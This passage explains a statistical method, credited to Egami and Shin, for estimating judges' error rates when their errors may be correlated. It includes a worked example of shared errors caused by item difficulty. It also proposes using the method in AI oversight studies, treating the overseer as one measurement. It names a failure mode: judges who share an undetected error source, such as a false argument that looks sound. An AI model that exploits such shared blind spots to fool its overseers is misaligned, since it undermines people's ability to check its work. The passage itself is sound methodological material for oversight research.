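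This allows for some shared errors. Suppose two judges are each right on 98% of easy items and 82% of hard ones, and half the items are hard. If they err independently within each group, both are wrong on 1.64% of all items. Their overall accuracy is 90%, so they would both be wrong on only 1% if their errors were independent across all items, and the variation in difficulty explains the whole difference.

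Egami and Shin developed the method for social scientists who use AI-labelled data in regressions, and it performed well in their validation study even though its main assumption held only approximately. An oversight study could treat the overseer as one of the measurements, because the method also estimates error rates. With more than three measurements, researchers can test whether the independence assumption fits the data. The method fails if the judges share a source of error that the recorded features don't capture, such as a false argument that looks just like a sound one.
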